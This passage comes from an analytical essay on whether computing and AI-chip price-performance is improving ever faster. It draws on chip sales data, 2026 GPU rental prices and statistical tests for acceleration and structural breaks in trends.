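The last term is the gain from switching, which is positive while users move to the cheaper kind of chip and zero once they stop. A changing mix can therefore make the index change faster even if neither kind of chip is improving any faster.

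Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much computing people did on each kind of chip, so they tried three assumptions. In two of them, GPUs start at 1% of computing in 2006, and their share grows by 10% a year in one and 30% a year in the other. The third uses the trend in GPUs' share of computing power in the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

| Assumption | GPU share at the end | T, 2005–2015 | T, 2015–2022 |
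|---|---|---|---|
| Processors only | 0% | 3.4 years | 21 years |
| Share grows 10% a year | 5% | 3.3 years | 16 years |
| Top500 trend | 45% | 3.0 years | 5.1 years |
| Share grows 30% a year | 50% | 3.3 years | 3.6 years |
| GPUs only (from 2006) | 100% | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |

How much of the slowdown after 2015 remains depends almost entirely on the assumed GPU share of computing. Nearly all of it remains if GPUs reached only 5% of computing, and almost none if they reached 50%.

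With the 50% share, the combined index improves slightly faster than GPUs alone, even though it includes many processors that were hardly improving. Only switching to GPUs can produce that result. GPUs averaged about a quarter of the index between 2015 and 2022, so progress within the two kinds of chip accounts for roughly 0.03 of the yearly 0.083 fall in the base-10 logarithm of cost, and switching accounts for the other 0.05.

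The effect is even clearer with breaks in 2006, 2013 and 2017. From 2017 to 2022, T was 4.7 years for processors and 4.8 years for GPUs, but only 2.4 years for the index in which the GPU share grew by 30% a year.

Switching to a GPU lowers the cost of computing for someone whose work runs equally well on one, but not for someone whose programs can't use one. The size of the reduction is also hard to measure, because SPEC scores and peak operations per second have no common unit. Any combined index therefore has to assume both how much cheaper GPUs are and how many people use them.

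Cloud computing prices can be tracked without choosing a chip, since customers pay for a service. Coyle and Hampton's UK price series for Amazon's cloud, adjusted for inflation and performance, fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market. It fell more slowly from the mid-2010s. Hampton reports that cloud prices fell by more than 90% in a decade, which implies an average T of less than three years. Part of that fall probably came from competition rather than better hardware.

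### Does the succession of chip types rescue the acceleration?

Kurzweil's theory predicts that each technology eventually slows and a new one takes over. A commenter on *How rapidly are GPUs improving in price performance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that slow progress in GPUs does not show slow progress in AI hardware because AI keeps switching to new kinds of chips. The commenter says the move from processors to GPUs in 2012 immediately raised performance 50-fold, and specialized units brought another jump starting in 2016.

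This is a fair objection to treating processors as the whole of computing. Their T of 21 years, or even 7.7, is a poor guide to the cost of AI work that had moved to GPUs. But a succession of chip types produces an acceleration only if the jumps are large or frequent enough to more than offset the slower progress between them.

Coyle and Hampton's rates allow a rough test for a hypothetical AI researcher who used ordinary processors from 2000 to 2012 and GPUs from 2012 to 2022. Price-performance rose about 40-fold in the first period and tenfold in the second. If the switch to GPUs itself brought the full 50-fold gain, the total is 20,000-fold in 22 years. The average T is then 1.5 years, the same as for processors in 2000–2005, before any slowdown. Adding AI Impacts' threefold gain from tensor cores shortens the average to 1.4 years, at the edge of the confidence interval for 2000–2005.

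Even on these generous assumptions, the succession of chips kept the long-run rate roughly constant. The 50-fold figure is for performance, so the gain per dollar would have been smaller if the GPUs cost more than the processors they replaced. The commenter supports the later jump by comparing operations per watt, which does not measure price-performance either. A larger gain per dollar from specialized chips could mean that the decline sped up, but only for work that those chips can do.

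## Have AI chips brought an acceleration since 2023?

The average AI chip bought in 2025 delivered nearly twice as much performance per dollar as the average chip bought in 2024, a far bigger gain than the year before. The gain is consistent with a shrinking doubling time, but most of it came from the arrival of a single generation of Nvidia chips, and renting AI chips became more expensive in 2026.

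### Three years of chip sales

Epoch AI estimated the quarterly sales of 24 AI chips from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter it added up the performance of every chip sold and divided the total by what buyers paid:

price-performance = Σ (performance of chip i × units sold) / Σ (price of chip i × units sold).

Chips are weighted by spending, so a chip that takes 60% of the spending gets 60% of the weight. Performance is measured as peak speed times bits per number, as in Gray's *What Next?*, so a shorter number format does not count as a gain by itself. Prices are in 2025 dollars and cover the chip module but not the server around it.

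Price-performance rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. A constant trend fitted to the twelve quarters gives growth of 49% a year, or a doubling time T of 1.7 years. The 90% interval is 36% to 66% a year, or a T of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November 2026, still gives this rate, but its underlying series stops at the end of 2025 because later sales estimates are incomplete.

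The prices are the weakest part of the data. Most of these chips have no public list price, so Epoch AI relies on reported deals and executives' statements. It uses one price per chip for the whole period, except for Nvidia's H100 and H200, which it prices at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Google and Amazon design chips for their own use, and Epoch AI prices these at what the companies pay manufacturers. That makes Google's TPU v6e look about six times as good value as an H100, whose price includes Nvidia's profit.

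### How one generation bends the line

Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, and almost all of the gain came afterward. The next table, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, shows average price-performance alongside the share of spending that went to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300.

| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Average price-performance (H100 in late 2025 = 1) | Gain on the previous quarter |
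|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0% | 0.92 | – |
| 2024 Q2 | 0% | 0.98 | 3% |
| 2024 Q3 | 0% | 1.03 | 6% |
| 2024 Q4 | 20% | 1.29 | 25% |
| 2025 Q1 | 47% | 1.60 | 24% |
| 2025 Q2 | 60% | 1.96 | 22% |
| 2025 Q3 | 72% | 2.27 | 16% |
| 2025 Q4 | 79% | 2.32 | 2% |

An analyst who knew nothing about chip generations could easily find a superexponential trend here. In a parabola fitted to the logarithms of all twelve averages, the rate of decline, g, rises by 0.38 a year. If the quarters were independent, that rise would be nearly six times its standard error. Extended to the end of 2030, the parabola gives a T of three months and a gain of about 10,000-fold in five years, compared with about sevenfold at a constant 49% a year.

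The parabola already fails within the sample, predicting a 24% gain in the last quarter of 2025 when the actual gain was 2%. Google was switching to a newer chip at the time, which makes that figure harder to interpret, but the main Nvidia chips alone show the same slowing. Their average gained 26%, 20% and 6% in the last three quarters. Once nearly everyone buys the newest chip, the average can hardly rise until a newer one appears.

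This pattern can appear even when technology improves at a constant pace. Suppose a new generation arrives every two years and doubles price-performance, so T is always two years. Buyers take one year to switch and then keep buying the same chip for another year. Average price-performance is flat for a year, doubles in the next, and is flat again in the third. A two-year record would show a sharp acceleration if it started with the flat year, or progress stopping if it started a year later.

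Epoch AI's record starts in the middle of the switch to the H100 and ends late in the next switch, to Blackwell. Its interval of 36% to 66% doesn't account for this timing, because it comes from resampling the same twelve quarters, which don't include another switch like the one to Blackwell.

Comparing chips at launch is fairer, because the result doesn't depend on how quickly buyers switch to newer ones. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016. Its data also cover two chips in between, the A100 of 2020 and the H100. In the table below, the A100's price is adjusted for US inflation since its launch, and the dates are approximate.

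| Step | Gain in price-performance | g | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) to A100 (2020) | 8.7-fold | 0.54 | 1.3 years |
| A100 (2020) to H100 (early 2023) | 1.5-fold | 0.15 | 4.7 years |
| H100 (early 2023) to GB300 (mid-2025) | 2.9-fold | 0.47 | 1.5 years |
| P100 to GB300 | 37-fold | 0.40 | 1.7 years |

The value of g tripled from the second-to-last step to the last, but the step before those was faster than either, so the H100 looks like unusually poor value for money rather than typical of the earlier trend. Over the full nine years T was 1.7 years, the same as in the sales data for 2023 to 2025. The exact match is luck, but these steps give no evidence that g is rising.

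### Better chips and a different mix

Since Epoch AI holds most prices fixed, existing chips hardly get cheaper in its data. If buyers had kept the mix of chip models they bought in mid-2024, their average price-performance would have risen by about 9% by the end of 2025, from general inflation and the assumed price cut on the H100. The actual average rose 2.4-fold, and nearly all of that gain came from buying different models.

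Most of that is real technical progress, because the models buyers switched to were mostly new and better. The average purchase improves as buyers switch to such models, and only the timing of the switching creates the false bend.

Some of the change came from the arrival and departure of one chip, the H20, rather than from new technology. The H20 is a slower version of Nvidia's H100-generation chips, made to comply with US limits on exports to China, and offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It entered the sales data in early 2024, accounted for about a tenth of spending for more than a year, and was gone by the end of 2025. Its arrival lowered the average during the flat period, and its departure raised the average during the boom. Without it, growth was about 14% a year in the first six quarters and 82% in the last six, and the jump in g between the two halves is nearly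 a quarter smaller.

The GB300 is also a smaller advance for some buyers than the table of launches suggests. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that its close relative, the B300, is about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, rather than the usual twice. Most of the GB300's advantage over the GB200 seems to come from that extra 4-bit speed, which doesn't help a buyer who needs 8-bit numbers. Replacing the GB300 with the GB200 in the table still gives a g of 0.44 since the H100, so the broad picture is the same.

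Peak speed could also understate progress. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, claims that Blackwell chips now produce 30 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write) per second as the previous generation did a year earlier. If that gain came from the chips, the figures here would leave out most of it. But the comparison is between new chips running this year's software and old chips running last year's, on demanding workloads chosen to show the difference, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from the hardware.

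### Nvidia's chips since 2007

A longer record might show whether the last few years were unusual. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, including their release prices in current dollars.

| Measure | Growth per year | T | Growth per dollar per year | T per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.4 years | 41% | 2.0 years |
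| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.7 years | 31% | 2.5 years |
| 64-bit speed, chips with few 64-bit units | 20% | 3.8 years | 5% | 14 years |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.3 years | 9% | 8.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years | 8% | 9.2 years |

The gap between the two growth columns comes from rising prices. Across the whole range of chips, release prices rose by 14.8% a year, doubling about every five years. For the fastest chip of each year, they rose by 22.7% a year, doubling every 3.4 years. The fastest chips therefore improved more quickly than the whole range in raw speed, but slightly more slowly per dollar.

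Memory matters because a processor often has to wait for data. For work that depends mainly on memory bandwidth, price-performance took more than nine years to double. The choice of measure affects the doubling time more than any acceleration proposed for the period.

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted one exponential to each measure, which assumes that g is constant. They aimed only to estimate its average and did not test whether it changed. Chips before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so their 32-bit speed stands in for 16-bit speed. The later addition of 16-bit hardware and tensor cores raised 16-bit speed by roughly a factor of ten, and the fitted line spreads that large jump over eighteen years.

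The study is still a useful baseline. In current dollars, the performance per dollar of the average purchase in Epoch AI's data improved by 45% a year from 2023 to 2025. Nvidia's 16-bit performance per dollar improved by 41% a year from 2007 to 2025. The two studies measure performance differently, and Epoch AI averages purchases while the other study averages models, but the gap of four percentage points is much smaller than the uncertainty in the 45% figure alone.

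Much of the difference between Epoch AI's new estimate of T, 1.7 years, and its earlier ones could come from changes in method rather than an acceleration. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Epoch's studies from 2023 and 2024 found that computing per dollar grew 30% a year, a T of 2.6 years. Those studies gave rarely used devices from many makers the same weight as the most popular chips, and they analyzed tensor cores separately.

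The same paper warns against an even faster figure. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the claim that the company's chips became a thousand times faster in eight years, which gives a T of 0.8 years. The figure is based on 16-bit speed in 2016 and 4-bit speed in 2024, and it leaves out price.

### Rents in 2026

Sales data stop at the end of 2025, but rental prices are available up to December 2026. The rental price of a particular chip is in effect a matched-model price, so it should fall as better chips arrive, and it did fall for a while.

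SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month about what they pay or charge for an H100 on contract, and checks the answers against actual deals. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a second index, which combines the survey with prices collected hourly from cloud companies and marketplaces. The largest clouds get the most weight. The table shows the midpoint of the range for one-year contracts beside the composite.

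| Period | H100, one-year contract, per hour | H100, composite index, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.98 | $6.62 |
| Last quarter of 2024 | $2.00 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $2.84 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $2.80 |

Between October and March, contract rents rose by 38% while the composite fell by 1%, though both figures come from the same firm and describe the same chip. SemiAnalysis explains that providers change their posted prices only occasionally, often after the contract market has moved. When demand rises, capacity runs out before posted prices change. By February, on-demand H100s had sold out, so customers couldn't rent one at the posted price.

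Over the long run, from late 2023 to March 2026, the rent of an H100 fell fast enough to halve about every two years in the composite, but only about every seven years in contracts. Much of the composite's steep fall was probably posted prices coming down toward what large customers already paid.

Other index makers also found that rents fell and then rose. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, the founder of the price-data company Silicon Data said that rents for all chips fell in 2025, and that on-demand rents at specialist clouds had risen 15% to 20% since January 2026. Ornn, which runs an exchange for computing power, recorded much larger price changes. According to Tunguz (2026), its price for the B200, a Blackwell chip, more than doubled in six weeks in March and April. The Ukrainian news report *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) gives later figures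 from Ornn and SemiAnalysis.

| B200 rent per hour in 2026 | Ornn | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 | – |
| April | $4.95 | $3.68 |
| Early September | $6.38 | $5.52 |
| Early December | $8.92 | $6.62 |

Ornn's price is about a third higher than SemiAnalysis' in both April and December, so both indices show rents rising by 80% between those months, provided SemiAnalysis' figures all come from one series. But the gap between them widened in the autumn. Since early September, rents have risen by 40% in one index and 20% in the other.

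The H100 figures are even less consistent. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, puts Ornn's price at $3.28 an hour on September 7, up 22% in a month, with large swings along the way. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of completed rentals at $2.74 in mid-October, up 4.6% in thirty days. The index was therefore about $2.62 in mid-September, a fifth below Ornn's price about a week earlier. The October report gives a median advertised price of $3.53.

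At the end of November, reports began to conflict over which way the market was moving. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply in the preceding weeks. A few days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* added that some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on capacity they had rented. According to Сизов, however, Ornn told reporters that it had seen only one small dip, when new US rules restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Silicon Data had found no effect on demand.

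Both accounts may be right, because they seem to describe different contracts. The indexes that were still rising track short-term rents. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, says that prices are falling for multi-year rentals. Those prices depend on expected future supply. A large seller can also cut its price without lowering prices across the market. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX reduced its Blackwell rent from $15.50 to about $11 an hour, and even the new price was above every index figure for the B200.

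Memory prices rose more than rents. SemiAnalysis estimates that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices were heading for about five times their level a year earlier for DDR5, the standard memory in servers, and about four times for LPDDR5, a low-power type. If memory normally halved in price every two years, a fivefold rise would undo more than four and a half years of price declines. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped planned purchases, which left fewer chips to rent. Sales data that cover only the price of the chip module would leave out most of these effects.

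### What rising rents can reveal about the technology

The B200's rent rose 80% between April and December because demand grew faster than supply, not because the chip had become that much slower or harder to make. In a shortage, providers can add whatever markup the last customer will pay. SemiAnalysis argued in the spring that using AI tools returned five to ten times their cost, so rents would have to rise a long way before customers stopped renting.

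Chip rents follow computing speed only loosely, even within the same week. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late-November rents of $2.95 for an H100 and $6.88 for an H200, a newer chip that has the same processor with more and faster memory. The H200 delivered less than half as much peak speed per dollar of rent, but customers who needed the memory paid for it anyway.

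Computing became more expensive to rent in 2026, so g was negative for customers who rent. This counts against any claim that their costs fell ever faster through 2026, but it doesn't show that chip technology slowed down. The technology may even have improved faster than before, because in a shortage demand can raise prices despite such gains.

Falling prices for AI services don't show that the cost of computing is falling faster, either. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that the price of tokens fell sharply in 2026 while GPU rents rose. He attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which requires cheaper hardware.

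The end of the shortage could produce another false acceleration. Suppose the technology keeps improving at a g of 0.40 and rents lose the whole 80% increase within a year. Reversing that increase adds 0.59 to g, so the measured rate for that year is 0.99 and T is about eight months. An analyst whose record starts in 2026 would see computing costs rise and then fall at that rate, even though the pace of the technology had not changed. If limited chip production keeps rents high for a decade, the same 80% lowers the average g over that decade by only 0.06.

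## How should a change in the doubling time be tested, and how much data does it take?

A parabola fitted to twelve quarters of AI chip sales showed a rise in g of nearly six standard errors, but most of that rise came from the arrival of one chip generation. A good test has to avoid false positives like this one and have enough statistical power to detect a real acceleration. Detecting changes of the size in dispute takes decades of data.

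The running example here is a fall in the doubling time T from 2.5 to 2.0 years over a decade. g then rises from 0.277 to 0.347, or by 0.0069 a year. An analyst could test for such a change in seven steps:

1. Choose the measure, the source of prices and the years to cover, and write the choices down before looking at the results.
2. Reduce the data to one value of price-performance a year, and plot the yearly change in its natural logarithm, which is that year's g.
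3. Fit a parabola to the logarithm of price-performance and estimate how fast g rises.
4. Calculate a standard error that allows for autocorrelation.
5. Compare the parabola with a break model, which has one constant g before some date and another after it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 without the earliest years.
7. Write down what each surviving model predicts, and check the predictions against later data.

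### Choices to make in advance

The trend can depend on whether an analyst uses list prices or market prices, 32-bit or 16-bit speeds, and the average purchase or the best machine. An analyst who tries five independent versions of a test at the 5% level has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice the versions overlap, so the chance is lower, but readers usually can't tell how many were tried.

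Break dates need the same care. Nagy and colleagues quote Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". In their main results, Coyle and Hampton fixed the breaks at 2005 and 2015 in every regression, instead of letting an algorithm pick the dates, so that the results would be comparable. Ordinary p-values are valid for fixed dates as long as nobody chose them by looking at the same prices.

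### The plot and the parabola

The plot of yearly g shows whether a change is spread over the whole record or comes from a few unusual years, but it will be noisy. If the natural logarithm of price-performance typically lies 0.5 above or below its trend, and each year's error is independent, the yearly values of g have a scatter of about 0.7, which is twice g itself when T is two years. Ten-year averages of g are much easier to read.

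For the formal test, let y be price-performance and t the number of years from the middle of the record. The parabola is

ln y = α + g_m · t + (a/2) · t² + ε,

where α is a constant, g_m is the rate in the middle year and ε is the error. The rate in any year is g_m + a · t, so a is the yearly change in g. In the running example a is 0.0069. If a is zero, T is constant.

Over a few decades, a parabola stays close to any other smooth acceleration, such as a double exponential or the hyperbola that Nagy and colleagues fitted, and it has only one more parameter than a straight line. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of 800 years of progress in small arms, used a similar curve, y = exp[θ₂ · (t − θ₁)²]. It has only two parameters because it forces g to be zero in year θ₁. That curve would not work here, because the test only works if a constant trend is a special case of the curve.

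### Shocks that fade and shocks that persist

A shortage might make computing 20% more expensive than usual for a year, after which prices return to the old trend line. This kind of shock fades, but others persist. If a better manufacturing process makes chips 20% cheaper and every later chip builds on it, costs keep falling from the new, lower level.

The simplest model of fading shocks is a fixed trend with independent errors, in which each year's distance from the line has nothing to do with the year before. The simplest model of persistent shocks is a random walk with drift:

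ln y_t = ln y_(t−1) + g + n_t,

where n_t is the shock in year t. Because each year starts from wherever the last one ended, the shocks add up.

If shocks persist, fitting the parabola by ordinary regression can greatly understate the standard error of the curvature. For a 43-year random walk, the estimated standard error is only about a fifth of its true size, so a trend with constant g would look significantly curved well over half the time.

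The correlation between successive values in the plot of yearly g is a simple way to distinguish a fixed trend from a random walk. It is about −0.5 for a fixed trend with independent errors and zero for a random walk. The fixed trend gives a negative correlation because an unusually good year makes that year's g too high and the next year's too low. With 30 years of data, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.18, which is just small enough to tell the two apart.

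For hardware prices, the random walk is the better starting point. Farmer and Lafond found that it forecast better on average and that successive yearly changes in a technology's cost tend to be positively correlated, whereas independent errors around a fixed trend would make them negatively correlated. To match the size of the forecast errors across their 53 technologies, they wrote each year's shock as v_t + 0.63 · v_(t−1), where v_t is new and v_(t−1) is carried over from the year before. This implies a correlation of 0.45 between successive changes. Part of that correlation may come from the data, because averaging a random walk over each year makes successive changes correlated.

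Some hardware shocks clearly fade, as when prices tend to come down again after a memory shortage ends. Most series probably contain both lasting and fading shocks, but Farmer and Lafond warn that most of their series are much too short for the standard tests of whether shocks persist.

A change in g can also be mistaken for the effect of persistent shocks. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* (1992) warns that analysts can draw wrong conclusions when they classify a series with a broken trend as a random walk. *Testing for shifts in trend with an integrated or stationary noise component* addresses this problem with a test for a change in trend that has nearly the same rate of false alarms whether shocks fade or persist.

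### How many years of data?

An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. One estimate in five falls more than 0.84 standard errors short of the true value, so to find a real change 80% of the time, the true value must be at least about 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84) from zero. The record must therefore be long enough that the standard error is no larger than the true value divided by 2.80.

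Under a fixed trend with n yearly points and independent errors of size s, the standard error of the coefficient on t² is about

s · √(180/n⁵).

The fifth power arises because the gap between a parabola and the best straight line through it grows with n². The squared gaps grow with n⁴, and there are n of them. In the running example the coefficient is a/2, or 0.00347. If s is 0.5, so that a typical good year is 65% above trend, the requirement is

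0.00347 = 2.80 × 0.5 × √(180/n⁵),

which gives an n of about 31 years.

Under a random walk, each yearly change is a separate measurement of g, with an error equal to that year's shock. The yearly change in g is then the slope of a straight line through those measurements, and its standard error is about

(shock size) · √(12/n³).

If the yearly shocks are 0.2, or about 22% in a typical year, solving 0.0069 = 2.80 × 0.2 × √(12/n³) gives n of about 43 years. That is 12 more years of data than in the fixed-trend case, even though the shocks are less than half the size of the errors there, because the shocks accumulate.

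The table shows the power of the test for records of different lengths. The last column uses the shock size of 0.24 that Farmer and Lafond estimated for transistor prices, with the correlation that matched their forecast errors.

| Years of data | Fixed trend, errors of 0.5 | Random walk, shocks of 0.2 | Random walk, correlated shocks of 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| 20 | 15% | 15% | 8% |
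| 30 | 72% | 38% | 17% |
| 40 | Over 99% | 72% | 33% |
| 50 | Over 99% | 94% | 57% |
| 60 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 80% |

With ten years of data, the test is practically useless. Its power is 5%, the same as if it reported a change at random one time in twenty.

These figures assume that g keeps rising by 0.0069 every year for the whole record. The doubling time T would then fall to 1.4 years after 31 years, 1.2 years after 43 and 1.0 year after 60. Under a random walk, T would therefore fall by more than half before an analyst had a good chance of confirming the decline.

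Larger changes are easier to detect. If g rose three times as fast, which would cut T from 2.5 years to 1.4 in a decade, about 20 years of data would be enough under either of the two simpler models. But if g rose by 0.069 in a single jump and then stayed constant, then under a random walk with shocks of 0.2, even an analyst who knew the date of the jump would need about 130 years of data on each side of it to detect the change.

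Real hardware series are noisier than the 43-year example. Farmer and Lafond put the typical yearly shock at 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. If the shocks were uncorrelated, the test would need about 48, 59 and 66 years of data, respectively. Their series cover 38, 20 and 37 years.

### More chips do not replace more years

Hundreds of chips do not provide hundreds of independent observations, because chips from the same year share that year's manufacturing processes, exchange rates, shortages and price wars. If one of these makes all of a year's chips 20% cheaper than the trend, an analyst who counts each chip separately will treat a single event as many separate pieces of evidence.

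Suppose the shared shock has a standard deviation of v, individual chips scatter around their year's average by u, and the dataset has m chips for each year. The variance of the yearly average is

v² + u²/m.

Adding more chips reduces the second term but not the first. With v = 0.2, u = 0.7 and 50 chips, the average has a standard error of 0.22. Treating the chips as independent would give 0.10, less than half the true figure. The 50 chips give as much information about the average as about 11 independent ones, and adding more chips from that year could never raise that number above about 13.

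The 470 graphics chips that Epoch AI compiled come from only 16 calendar years. Coyle and Hampton's regressions also pool many chips from each year. Errors within a year can be correlated, so treating each chip as independent would overstate the certainty of their results. An analyst can avoid this by reducing the data to one value a year, or by keeping all the chips and using clustered standard errors, which allow for the correlation. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small, however, when a record has few years.

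Quarterly or monthly prices don't help much either. In a random walk, a year's shock is the sum of the smaller shocks within it, so splitting three years of data into twelve quarters gives four times as many points but no better estimate of how g is changing.

### Looking for a break at an unknown date

Suppose an analyst notices a bend around 1985 and tests for a break in that year. The ordinary p-value is the chance of a bend that large at one date fixed in advance. But if the bend had been in 1975, the analyst would have tested 1975 instead. The analyst therefore needs the chance of a bend that large at any date, which is much higher.

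The usual theory of likelihood ratio tests assumes that every parameter has a true value that can be estimated from the data. If g never changed, the break date has no true value, because every date describes the data equally well. The test statistics therefore do not follow their usual distributions, as Andrews (1993) explained in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*.

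The analyst calculates the test statistic for every possible break date, takes the largest, and compares it with the largest value likely to arise by chance in a series with no break. Dates very near either end have too little data on one side, so the search usually covers the middle 70% of the record. For a change in one parameter, the corrected table in Andrews (2003) gives a 5% threshold of 3.79 for a single date in the middle of the record and 8.68 for the search. The statistic is roughly the square of the number of standard errors, so the search raises the threshold from about 1.95 standard errors to 2.95. An analyst who searched but kept the lower threshold would find a break in roughly 30% of series that had none.

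Even the higher threshold is too low for small samples. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested a forecasting model of US economic growth on about 50 years of quarterly data. The largest test statistic was 27, which gave a p-value of 0.008 under large-sample theory. Hansen then simulated many series with no break and ran the same search on each. This raised the p-value to 0.106, so the break was no longer significant. Computing records with one value a year have even fewer observations, so analysts should use the same kind of simulation to test them.

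Searching for the largest statistic is also a relatively weak way to find small changes. Documentation from Stata, a statistics program, recommends averaging the statistics over all dates when the expected change is small.

Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, developed tests that allow for more than one break. An analyst finds the best single break, splits the record there and searches each part again. Each step tests the current number of breaks against one more. The threshold for accepting another break rises with the number of segments, because chance could produce a break in any of them. In an earlier working paper, Bai and Perron (1995) showed that if a record has two breaks, a search for one finds whichever explains more of the variation. A search of the whole computing record would therefore tend to find the mid-1940s break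 first and could find the 1980s break only afterward.

Their tests do not allow explanatory variables with a trend, such as the calendar year. An analyst should therefore apply them to the yearly values of g rather than to price-performance itself, because a change in the rate appears as a change in the average of g. For the trend line, Kejriwal and Perron's *A sequential procedure to determine the number of breaks in trend* provides a similar sequence of tests that works whether shocks fade or persist.

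A significant result from a break test also doesn't prove that a break happened. Andrews showed that his tests have some power against any pattern of changing parameters, so a smooth acceleration can produce a significant result too.

Telling a smooth acceleration from a single break takes even longer than detecting that something changed. In the running example with random shocks of 0.2, the data after 43 years would be only about 2.7 times as likely under the true smooth curve as under the best single break. The ratio would reach 20 after about 62 years.

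### Two breaks in the computing record

Nagy and colleagues' likelihood ratio test for a piecewise exponential treats the break date as an ordinary extra parameter, so the gain in log likelihood must exceed 3.0 to be significant at the 5% level. This treatment has no theoretical justification, and the size of the resulting error depends on how long shocks last. For a bend in a fixed trend with independent errors, a rough calculation that allows for a search over the middle 70% of dates gives a threshold of 3.2, which is close to 3.0. If shocks persist, the test becomes a search for a change in average g, and Andrews's threshold of 8.68 corresponds to a gain of 4.3. A result that just passed the 3.0 threshold would then have a true p-value of about 16% instead of 5%. Nagy and colleagues' errors fade gradually, so their case lies between these two. In large samples, any of their six series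 with a reported p-value below about 0.013 would pass even the stricter threshold. The problem with the break date doesn't affect the test of their hyperbola's shape parameter.

The same correction, and one for autocorrelation, make Nordhaus's 1985 jump of more than six standard errors less certain. His rates of decline average 0.36 a year for 1945–1985 and 0.67 for 1985–2006, a difference of 0.31. If yearly shocks were like those in transistor prices, with the correlation that Farmer and Lafond found, that difference would be about 3.5 standard errors. The p-value is then about 1% after allowing for the date of the jump being unknown.

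Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks. Their fitted line implies a yearly shock of about 0.29 for a technology whose g is 0.35. With shocks of that size, the p-value for 1985 rises to about 6%. A break in the 1980s is still likely, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the figure of six standard errors suggests.

The date of a break is uncertain too. With the smaller shocks, the method in Hansen's lecture gives a 95% interval for the date of the 1985 jump of about 13 years either way. For a jump of only 0.069, the size of the change in the running example, the interval would be about 90 years either way, even with uncorrelated shocks of 0.2.

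### Leaving out early years and waiting for later ones

The first and last points have the most influence on a fitted parabola. If a historian overstates the computing per dollar of the first machine in a 31-year record by a factor of two, an ordinary regression's estimate of the yearly rise in g goes up by about 0.0013, nearly a fifth of the rise in the running example. Repeating the test without the earliest years shows how much the result depends on a few poorly documented machines.

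It also separates acceleration within the electronic era from the change that began that era. In Nordhaus's record, g was close to zero for almost a century before 1945, so any parabola fitted to the whole record will curve strongly. A straight line fitted to his six rates since 1945 still has g rising by 0.0045 a year, but the standard error is 0.0044. This test is rough because neighboring rates in his regression are not independent.

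That result isn't good evidence against acceleration, because Kurzweil's formula implies that g rose by an average of 0.0053 a year between 1950 and 2000, which is very close to the estimate. Nordhaus's postwar record is about equally compatible with Kurzweil's acceleration and with none. A single jump in 1985 fits the six rates better than the straight line does, leaving less than a third as much unexplained variation, but the date was chosen after seeing the data, which favors the jump.

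Later data give a cleaner test because they could not have influenced the choice of curve or break date. But even if an analyst knew the starting value of g exactly, it would take 27 years of new data to detect with 80% power that g was rising by 0.0069 a year, assuming a random walk with shocks of 0.2.

Data from a few recent years can reveal only a very large change. Suppose the shocks are the same as before and the true g is 0.35 and has not changed. The average g over three years will fall between 0.12 and 0.58 in 95% of cases, so the measured T could easily be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.6 years. Searches for the largest break statistic also have little power to detect a change near the end of a record. For this situation, Hansen describes another test by Andrews, which compares the last few observations with every earlier stretch of the same length. Applied to AI chips, it would show how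 often earlier three-year periods departed as far from the long-run trend as 2023–2025 did.

### What each kind of trend would look like

The next table lists observations that would help tell the three trends apart. Each is a pattern expected on average, and noise could hide any of them in a short record.

| Observation | Constant T | Smoothly shrinking T | Single break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year averages of g | Vary around one level | Rise through most of the record | Vary around one level, then around a higher one |
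| Parabola fitted to the whole record | No curve | Upward curve | Upward curve |
| Parabola fitted only to the years after the best break date | No curve | Upward curve, about as strong as before | No curve |
| Best break date as new years arrive | Moves around unpredictably | Moves about one year later for every two years added | Stays about the same |
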